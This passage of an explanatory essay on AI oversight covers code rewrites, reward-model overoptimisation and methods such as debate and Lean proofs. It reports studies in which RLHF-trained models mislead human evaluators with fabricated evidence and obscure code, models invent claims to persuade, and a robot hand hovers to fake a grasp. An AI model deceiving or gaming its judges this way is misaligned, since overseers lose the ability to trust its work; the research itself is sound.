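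Sumner also read a lot of the old and new code side by side, and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences. Reading a sample like this can reveal a process that is going badly wrong, but it can easily miss rare faults. The rewrite introduced 19 known *regressions*, things that used to work and no longer did. If each came from a different line in a million lines of code, someone who read 10,000 of those lines at random would have had only about a 17% chance of seeing any of them.

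Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, while Rust removes one kind of assertion from the version that users get. One of Bun's assertions contained code that the program needed, so the test version ran correctly but the released version skipped that code. As in the chess position where one small change reversed the usual answer, anyone who knew the Zig line would have been inclined to approve the Rust one.

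Sumner's team had fixed all 19 by the time of writing, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. After the merge, the team added programs that continuously feed Bun's parsers unusual input, which led to about 15 more fixes.

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to Rust. The new version has 800,000 lines, according to Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. The pull requests still averaged more than 6,000 lines each, too many for most people to read closely in a day. But when a team replaces a program in stages, a new fault probably comes from the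 latest stage, so the team has much less code to search.

Both projects had an advantage that most AI-written code lacks. The old program already did roughly the right thing, so the teams could check whether the new one behaved the same way. OpenAI describes a product that three engineers built in five months by directing agents, with about a million lines of code and 1,500 pull requests. There was no earlier version to compare it with. Tests for a new product have to be based on someone's idea of what it should do, and if an agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong in the same way.

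## What happens when a system is trained to win the judge's approval

A reviewer's hit rate is measured on one particular set of code changes. If a developer trains the agent on the reviewer's approvals, the agent learns to submit a different set, with more of whatever the reviewer approved. That includes both good code and code whose faults the reviewer missed. So even if the reviewer misses few faults at first, most of the faults in the code they review can end up being the kinds they miss.

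### How selection finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge rates some options and the system uses the highest-rated one. Each rating is the option's true quality plus the judge's error. True quality averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. The error also averages 0, so the judge has no general bias for or against unfamiliar options. But the error's standard deviation is 0.5 on familiar options and 2 on unfamiliar ones.

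The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, and a variance is the square of a standard deviation. Ratings of familiar options therefore have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. Ratings of unfamiliar options have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-rated of 100 familiar options gets a rating of about 2.8, and the best-rated of 100 unfamiliar ones gets about 5.6.

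Only part of a high rating reflects quality. With bell curves, that part equals quality's share of the variance:

expected true quality = rating × 1/(1 + error variance)

The fraction is called the *shrinkage factor*. It is 1/1.25 = 0.8 for familiar options and 1/5 = 0.2 for unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar options | Unfamiliar options |
|---|---|---|
| How often the judge picks the better of two | 85% | 65% |
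| Rating of the best-rated of 100 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Its expected true quality | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Amount by which the judge overrates it | 0.6 | 4.5 |

If the system can choose from all 200 options, it picks an unfamiliar one more than 99% of the time and gets about half the quality it would get if it could choose only from the familiar ones.

Adding just ten unfamiliar options to the 100 familiar ones lowers the expected quality of the judge's top-rated option from 2.2 to about 1.35, and that option is unfamiliar about two-thirds of the time. Yet the judge's accuracy on random pairs from this pool would fall only from 85% to 82%. Average accuracy gives every option equal weight, but the system uses only the top-rated one, and the options that the judge overrates most tend to be rated highest.

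*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found a similar gap with corrupted preference data. A reward model's accuracy on pairs hardly changed, but the answers it selected got worse. When the researchers swapped participants' recorded preferences for the opposite ones, participants also failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

Within either group, searching through more options still helps in this example. The best-rated of 10,000 unfamiliar options is worth about 1.7, compared with 1.1 for the best-rated of 100. The harm comes from moving to options that the judge rates less accurately. But the example assumes that errors follow a bell curve. If huge errors are more common than a bell curve implies, the highest ratings can be almost entirely error, and more searching can bring the winner's quality back towards the average.

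Training a language model has much the same effect as picking from a list, because the model tries many outputs and shifts towards the ones that score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats training harder and choosing from more candidates as two forms of *optimisation pressure*. The paper uses "sycophancy" to mean endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief.

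### The second error, from label to prediction

A reward model only predicts what people would say, so its score contains both the person's error about the output and the model's error about the person. If these errors are independent, their variances add. If the reward model's own error on unfamiliar options also has a standard deviation of 2, the shrinkage factor falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 4), or one-ninth. The best-rated of 100 options then scores about 7.5 but has a true value of about 0.8.

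The two errors need different remedies. If a reward model scores gibberish highly, anyone who reads the output will notice, and the developer can collect labels on similar outputs and retrain. If the reward model correctly predicts that people will approve confident wrong answers, a person who checks the output will approve it too, and more labels from the same people would make the model better at predicting their mistake.

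Even a reward model that is accurate on its training data can produce a bad policy. Suppose a chatbot should refuse dangerous requests, and one in a thousand of the reward model's training examples has a cat emoji in place of every space. If the reward model gives top marks to harmful answers written this way but scores everything else perfectly, its average error is at most a thousandth of the full range. A chatbot trained to maximise the score could still answer every dangerous request with cat emojis for spaces, and the reward model would be wrong every time.

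The emoji example comes from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which calls the problem *error-regret mismatch*, where *regret* is how far a policy falls short of the best one. The paper proves that if the training data covers every possible action in every situation, and the reward model's average error is small enough, the resulting policy is guaranteed to be good. But the permitted error is proportional to how often the rarest case appears in the data, so for a language model it would be too small to reach.

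Their proof also shows that sometimes no choice of training data is safe. Suppose a developer accepts an average error of 1%, and there are 100 bad ways for the system to behave that have no situations and actions in common. However the developer divides up the data, at least one of the 100 gets no more than 1% of it. A reward model could be completely wrong about that one and still stay within the 1% average error. Fluri and colleagues stress that this is a worst case. They show that such a reward model could exist, but not how often real training would produce one.

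### When more training makes the answers worse

*Reward-model overoptimisation* occurs when a system's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of a human. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimised language models against these smaller models.

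They measured optimisation by the *KL divergence*, K, which describes how far a trained model's outputs have moved from the original's. If a system picks the best of N answers, the usual formula is K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing from 100 gives a K of about 3.6. The gold score at first rose in proportion to the square root of K, but it fell once K passed a certain point.

The gold model counts as correct by definition, so this experiment contains only the second error. If a person with mistaken beliefs had taken the gold model's place, the measured curve would not have shown the harm those beliefs did.

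Doing without a separate reward model doesn't prevent the decline. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons directly. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same kind of curve fits DPO and similar methods:

quality = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of K, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Quality peaks when log d reaches α/β − 1 and falls after that. The researchers measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, so this result, too, depends on a stand-in for true quality.

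More labels raise the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score its picks reached. That peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a developer who started with a thousand would need about a trillion.

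Like the worked example, their model treats training as choosing among bell-curve draws with imperfect information. Its rule for when to stop is to let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### People judging answers trained for approval

Casper and colleagues predicted in 2023 that RLHF would reward models for misleading people whenever doing so could earn approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

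The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. In the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. In the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. Evaluators saw 250 questions per task, never saw the same question twice, and didn't know which version of the model had answered.

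| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, a figure that *The Policy Cliff* (2025) repeats. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

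The evaluators approved more errors because the trained model's answers had changed in ways that got past their usual checks. Harder questions can't explain the rise, because Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. Less effort doesn't explain it either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The tasks were also familiar to the evaluators, who read passages and wrote Python regularly.

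The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One of these programs passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but often failed the first test a person tried.

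When the researchers instead rewarded models for actually being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF itself.

### How much of that result survives

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received no passage, so it couldn't check the answers, and the training couldn't teach the model to answer correctly. When they repeated the training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

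They then gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer language model that could read it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of overoptimisation. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall. They tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study.

Wen's team replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers shorten their inputs and that hurried people can't check a long passage either. The second point has some merit, because a reward model without the passage is like a judge who can't verify an answer. In the worked example's terms, its error variance is so large that the shrinkage factor is close to zero. But the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice, and a developer who noticed that a model couldn't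 see the text it was answering questions about would fix that first.

The evaluators approved more wrong answers, so the study shows that ordinary reward training can produce answers that fool people who are trying to catch mistakes. How often this happens in a sound training process is much less certain. The programming result is better supported, though it comes from only ten evaluators and the rise in their error rates was barely significant. About a third of the problems were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

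### Judges who can't check

Later experiments have mostly used simulated judges, which makes it easier to see what training does when a judge cannot check a claim. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), language models earned reward only for shifting a simulated listener's belief. After 100 training steps against a stubborn listener, one model went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six. Its use of false information was more widespread with the stubborn listener than with a neutral one, presumably because it needed stronger claims to win the stubborn listener over and was not penalized for making them up.

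The timing of the judgement matters too. A shopper may be pleased to hear that a television has the feature they want, then think less of the advice when they plug it in and find that it doesn't. *RLHS* (2025) trained models in a simulated marketplace. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real benefit to the customer fell until it was negative. When ratings came after a simulation of what happened next, the benefit rose and ended up positive. This is some evidence that the judge's values were fine and only information was missing.

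*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of the models' responses got the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%. On a marketplace test, the models also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

Replacing the person with a language model doesn't remove the problem. According to the review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a system trained against an AI judge that has no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing, and these answers can also fool judges from other model families. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which a software bug reversed a label, so an agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses counted as mistakes. As a result, an automatic process for improving the agent's instructions deleted its tax rules, and the agent's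 score went up.

Developers often average several reward models to reduce such errors. In the worked example, averaging 16 judges with independent errors would cut the error variance on unfamiliar options from 4 to 0.25, making them as safe to choose from as familiar ones. But if half of the original variance comes from errors that all the judges share, the variance can't fall below 2 and the shrinkage factor can't rise above one-third, however many judges are averaged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that judges trained on related data can share exactly the errors that optimisation finds. Averaging reduces overoptimisation in practice but doesn't eliminate it.

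### When an imperfect judge still helps

A judge who makes many errors can still be useful. Aouad and colleagues ran one version of their experiment with so much noise that 33.6% of the labels changed, and the best achievable quality still grew with more data in much the same way. But they drew each label separately, and the noise mostly affected pairs of similar quality, so these were random errors of the kind that average out. A judge who is consistently wrong about one kind of answer would be a harder test.

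In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used judges whose errors were more systematic. They had small language models write demonstrations and compare answers, then trained larger models on the results. The tasks were solving school mathematics problems, writing database queries and following instructions safely.

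The larger models consistently outperformed the small models whose demonstrations they were trained to imitate, probably because they already had much of the skill from earlier training and the demonstrations only had to bring it out. They still picked up some of the small models' errors, and did much worse than models trained on correct demonstrations.

Training with DPO on the small models' comparisons then added little or nothing, and sometimes did harm. DPO penalises moving away from the starting model. When this penalty was weak, the models overoptimised, and when it was strong, they couldn't change enough to unlearn the errors they had copied. DPO did work when the researchers supplied perfect comparisons instead, and it worked best with a weak penalty.

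Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the same comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. The developer splits the demonstrations in half and trains a model on each half.
2. Each model answers the questions from the half it hasn't seen.
3. The judge compares each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. The developer replaces demonstrations where the judge preferred the new answer, up to 15% of the total, starting with the most confident choices.
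5. The developer trains a new model from scratch on the revised demonstrations, and the process repeats.

Asking the judge before replacing demonstrations did better than DPO in all four simulated settings. The data becomes more accurate as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. Replacing demonstrations without asking the judge made performance worse, so even the judge's weak comparisons contained useful information.

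The worked example suggests why the method is safer. The judge only chooses between two answers, and neither model has been trained to please that judge. The better-rated of two unfamiliar options gets an average rating of about 1.3 and is worth about 0.25, so the judge overrates it by about 1, compared with 4.5 for the top-rated of 100. The gain per round is small, but the system has much less error to exploit.

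Ye and colleagues also tried the method with people, who had a minute or two to write each demonstration and up to a minute for each comparison. Refinement again did better than DPO over two rounds. The results looked most like the simulations with poor demonstrations but reliable comparisons, so people seem to have compared these answers quite well despite the time limits. The human study is therefore weak evidence about judges who don't understand what they are comparing. The researchers didn't test RLHF with a separate reward model.

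Better results after training don't prove that the judge's approvals were informative. The review of reasoning models mentions settings in which random rewards also improved performance, because of what the model had already learned and how training works. To find out whether people's judgements helped, a developer would need to compare the results of training on them with the results of training on random ones.

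### Estimating when the judge is wrong

If the developer in the worked example knew how large the judge's errors were, they could correct for them by multiplying each rating by its shrinkage factor. The 5.6 would become 1.1 and the 2.8 would become 2.2, so the familiar option would win. The developer could do this without making the judge any more accurate.

Several methods try to estimate how reliable the labels are from the labels themselves. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating the true preferences and scoring each annotator by how well their labels match those estimates. *RE-PO* (2025) does something similar while the language model is training, and gives suspicious labels less weight. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, lets the chance of a reversed label vary from one comparison to another.

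*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own reliability, w:

probability of the recorded label = ½ + (w − ½)m

Here m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the label agrees with the model's current estimate of the true preference. The method uses the label as given when w is 1, ignores it when w is ½, and reverses it when w is 0. Since a low enough w could explain away any label, the method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable and look for the few that don't fit.

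That assumption holds only when judges make different mistakes. The two programmers in the earlier example agreed on 90 of 100 code changes, and both missed all 16 unfamiliar faults. A method that infers reliability from agreement would help with the ten sound changes they disagreed about, but it would treat their approval of the faulty code as correct. A system trained on the result would learn to write more faults of that kind.

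Catching errors that annotators share requires information from outside the labels, such as what the annotators know. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the standard preference formula according to how well an annotator could be expected to judge each answer. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those built with existing methods.

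*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the judge believes has happened. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera instead, and people watching the video approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knows what those people believed can still infer from their approval that they value grasping, and can then reward actual grasps in training.

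In the theory, a person values an outcome by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much they care about it. Their feedback follows the same sum, but uses the features they believe are present. If the beliefs are known and varied enough, the developer can work out the values from the feedback. But if a reviewer believes all tidy code is correct and all untidy code is faulty, no amount of feedback can show whether they care about tidiness or correctness. The developer would have to show them tidy code that the reviewer can see is wrong. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to estimate what people believe, but they haven't tested this.

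## What makes judgement more reliable, and what can replace it

People tend to give better labels when they control the robot, and they take over more smoothly when warned earlier. Four grandmasters may also have learned a little from AlphaZero's own lines. But in each case, a person still has to judge the machine's work alone. As the work gets harder, an obvious next step is to have another AI system help.

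### Help from another AI system

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Their simpler explanation for part of the original result is that many successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. That strategy depends on the person knowing things the model doesn't, and in a situation that only an AI would create, the person may know very little.

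Recchia and colleagues therefore tested people on subjects they didn't know: law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, each with two possible answers. They knew the model was usually right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after questioning the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its answer every time.

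Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but the overall difference in accuracy was too small to be clear.

The second study gave people much more time. The 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, reading the model's answer to each and then researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of points to check, written by the same model. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. As people researched, they became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people trusted the whole answer more whenever they found support for any part of it.

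Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 freelancers, though two others did worse than almost everyone. The group is too small to show that people are better off without the model, but the model's answer doesn't seem to have added much to 20 minutes of research.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

A developer can send people only the cases where the AI is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, each either accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker rated every sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. Human judgements replaced the AI's on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

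| Judge | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 sentences where the AI was least sure |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People shown the AI's evidence, by majority vote | not tested | 84.5% |

People did worse on the 280 sentences than on the rest, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. Using people's answers for those sentences got about 30 more of them right, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people could see the AI's evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on a new set. People from earlier rounds could take part in the round with evidence, so practice may explain some of the further improvement.

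The effect of the AI's help on accuracy depended heavily on what raters saw. In a comparison of individual raters, seeing the AI's search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences where the AI's verdict was right, and made no clear difference where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

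By a later round, practice had raised unaided raters' accuracy on the full set from 75% to 83%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. On this task, some practice helped people as much as the best AI assistant did.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks, such as spotting deception and unsafe plans, using judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and an AI model 65.3%, but they often failed on different items. On 12.7% of all items the committee was right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

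Nobody can know that, and some of the 12.7% must be luck, because a coin flip would correct half of the model's mistakes on questions with two possible answers. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the two answers did 0.3 points worse on average than always using the better source.

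Shi and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance. In one, people chose from up to three answers suggested by the model. In the other, the model split the task into smaller questions and filled in most of them. People corrected about 37% of the model's errors without help and about 21% with it, although help improved their results on items the model had got right. When the model's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, people seldom picked the right one. On one set of questions about deception, they did so 11% of the time. The researchers caution that their comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused the change.

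A drop in corrections is a serious problem for anyone who uses people as a check. If the help leads the judge to repeat the model's mistakes, the judge's label is no longer independent evidence. A developer would see higher average accuracy and more agreement between people and the model, and could easily take both as good news.

### Debate with a weaker judge

In *debate*, one AI system defends an answer and another can attack it, so the judge doesn't have to find the flaws alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with language models as judges, not people. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

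Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings, compared with giving the judge input only from the model that proposed the solution. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less itself once it had the critic's assessment. For one judge, the share of correct verdicts in which it had worked through the solution itself fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

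Five pairings are too few to show which of the two problems mattered more. But the result does give developers something to measure before they rely on a critic. It also suggests that they could save effort by stopping after the critic's first message, which produced nearly all of the benefit. Further rounds of argument added nothing.

It isn't clear that people would benefit in the same way. Jain and colleagues found that human raters were about as accurate after seeing two AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts as they were without help. A critic could still help with unfamiliar situations if it had more information about them than the judge, since checking a specific objection is often easier than finding it. For example, a programmer who would never have suspected a duplicate-handling bug can confirm it by running the input that triggers it. But a critic won't raise the objection if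 it has the same blind spots as the system it is criticising. Shi and colleagues found that two AI models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's.

### Asking each expert only what they can rule out

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses answers like this to measure an AI system's accuracy on questions that no single expert could answer.

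Each question has *K* possible answers, each in a different expert's field. For every question, the developer asks a randomly chosen expert whether the correct answer is in their field. If the expert says yes, the developer knows the correct answer, and if not, the developer can rule out one wrong answer, which Yin and colleagues call a *complementary label*.

If the AI's answer is right, it can't be the one the expert correctly ruled out. If it is wrong, it is one of *K* − 1 wrong answers, and the expert has ruled out one of those at random, so the two match with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Let *A* be the AI's accuracy and *q* the share of questions on which it avoided the answer that was ruled out. Then 1 − *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which gives:

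A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 85% (3 × 0.95 − 2).

Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the developer needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many to reach the same precision, where *K* is the number of possible answers and *A* is the share of the time the AI is right. That is about 3.4 times as many in this example, but 71 times with 16 possible answers and an AI that is right 20% of the time.

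The method worked well in tests on standard question sets. On one set of medical exam questions, the AI's accuracy was 92.7% according to the full answer key and 91.9% according to an estimate that combined a limited number of full answers with complementary labels. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI workflows, and the resulting workflows outperformed ones designed by hand. But they generated the experts' answers from the answer key, so every "no" was correct. The tests therefore show that the arithmetic works, but they don't show whether real experts know what lies outside their field.

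Experts could misjudge unfamiliar cases. A cardiologist might fail to recognise a very unusual heart attack and rule out the right answer, and the AI would then lose credit for getting it right. The formula magnifies such mistakes, because an error of one percentage point in *q* changes the estimate by *K* − 1 points, or 15 points when there are 16 possible answers. The problem might also belong to nobody's field, in which case every expert would correctly say it isn't in theirs. Since the developer asks only one expert about each question, nobody would notice that no field fits.

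### Letting the judge decline

Another way to ask less of people is to let them decline to judge, or to discard the labels they are unsure about. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much this helps when ten AI safety researchers compared research proposals written by a language model. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The table shows how often their preferences matched those of researchers outside the pair. Guessing would match about 50% of the time.

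| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't help, and keeping only the confident judgements helped a little, but doing both clearly helped. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, which a short conversation can fix. But the 68% comes from only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, so the developer would have to discard more than four-fifths of the data.

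Declining to judge works only if people know when they are likely to be wrong. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment didn't, and neither did the chess players who were misled by a familiar-looking position.

The developer also has to decide what the system should do in the states nobody labelled. If the states experts decline to label are mostly strange ones, discarding those cases leaves the learner with the least guidance where it is most likely to make a mistake. A refusal is more useful if it leads to another step, such as asking another expert, running a test or having the system stop.

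### Waiting for the result

People can often judge a result even when they can't judge the decision that led to it. A student who can't tell how far a robot arm should turn can see whether the object came free. In the simulated marketplace described earlier, a model trained on ratings collected after the purchase gave better advice than one trained on ratings collected immediately.

Judging a decision by its outcome removes much of the difficulty of a strange state, because the outcome is usually more familiar than the route to it. But when luck is involved, a single result is weak evidence about the decision. If one action works 60% of the time and another 50%, it takes about 200 trials of each before the expected difference in their success rates is twice its standard error, which is far more trials than a strange state that comes up once can provide.

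A result also doesn't show which step caused it. If a robot makes 300 movements and then drops a glass, the label "failed" applies to the whole run, while a correction would have identified the bad movement. For some tasks, waiting for the result is too slow or too dangerous. A fault in a program may take months to appear, and a car that wrongly ignores an obstacle may hit it.

The judge also has to see the real result, which the people who approved the simulated robot hand's apparent grasp did not.

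### Tests and proofs

Automatic checks don't require anyone to understand the work. Software tests are one example, and Sumner's team relied on them when they converted Bun to Rust. But tests cover only the inputs that a person or program has tried. A computer can also check a mathematical proof, which can cover every case.

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs as code. A small program at its centre, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether the argument is elegant or whether any person would have thought of it.

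In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a fluid that starts out smooth and at rest can develop a *singularity*, a point where the equations break down, in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents working together found the result, and a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, gave mathematicians confidence that it was correct. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that translating the argument into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours, and that anyone can run the check. Because Lean verified the proof, nobody had to judge the agents' reasoning step by step, however strange it was.

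People still had to judge what had been proved. The official problem description contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would resolve the problem. OpenAI's proof establishes C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Lean can't determine whether that is the case people care about. A physicist who wanted to know what happens without an outside force would need a different theorem.

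Someone also has to confirm that the Lean version of C means the same as the official one. Naskręcki warns in the lecture slides *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026) that "a green checkmark can still certify the wrong theorem". Roughly, C asserts that for some starting conditions and some force, no smooth solution exists. If the person or AI that wrote the Lean version had accidentally defined "solution" so strictly that nothing could qualify, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short, worthless proof of it.

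Checking the statement suits a human judge much better than checking the proof. The statement is usually far shorter, and mathematicians have worked with terms like "smooth" and "solution" for their whole careers. They can also test the definitions, for instance by proving that a well-known simple flow counts as a solution. The kernel checks the unfamiliar part, the proof, so people only have to judge the kind of material they are used to.

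Software is harder, because someone has to write down what the program is supposed to do. If a developer asks only for proof that a sorting program always returns its list in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes, since an empty list is never out of order. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A reader commenting on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that verification can show whether a program does what someone wrote down, but not whether they wrote down the right thing. The same reader thinks that making proofs easier to produce will help, because people can revise a statement and try again more often.

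Optimisation makes mistakes in the statement more dangerous. If a developer rewards an AI system for every proof that Lean accepts, and lets the system write its own statements, the easiest rewards will come from accidentally trivial statements. The developer can avoid much of this problem by having people finalise the statement before the system starts work.

### When the answer key is wrong

Many problems have a definite answer but no formal proof, so developers compare the AI's answer with one worked out by an expert. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 right.

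The model scored lower on the first marking. Chandra and colleagues then went back to the experts about several answers marked wrong and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's.

This becomes more common as models improve. Suppose a model is right on 98% of problems and the answer key on 95%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 7% of the problems, and the key will be wrong in about 70% of those disagreements. If a developer trained the model on that key, most of the penalties would fall on correct answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found a similar problem in six existing physics tests. Experts audited the cases counted as errors and traced 63% to faults in the tests, such as wrong solutions and ambiguous questions.

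The physics case is also encouraging about people. The experts had missed their mistakes while working alone, but they found and corrected them once a conflicting answer gave them a reason to look again. That is easier in physics than in many other fields because an expert can redo a calculation. If the model and the expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look.

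### Judgements with nothing to check against

The choice of which physics problem to work on is much harder to check than the solution. Chandra and colleagues report from their own experience, not from measurement, that AI agents asked for new problems tend to dwell on details people find uninteresting.

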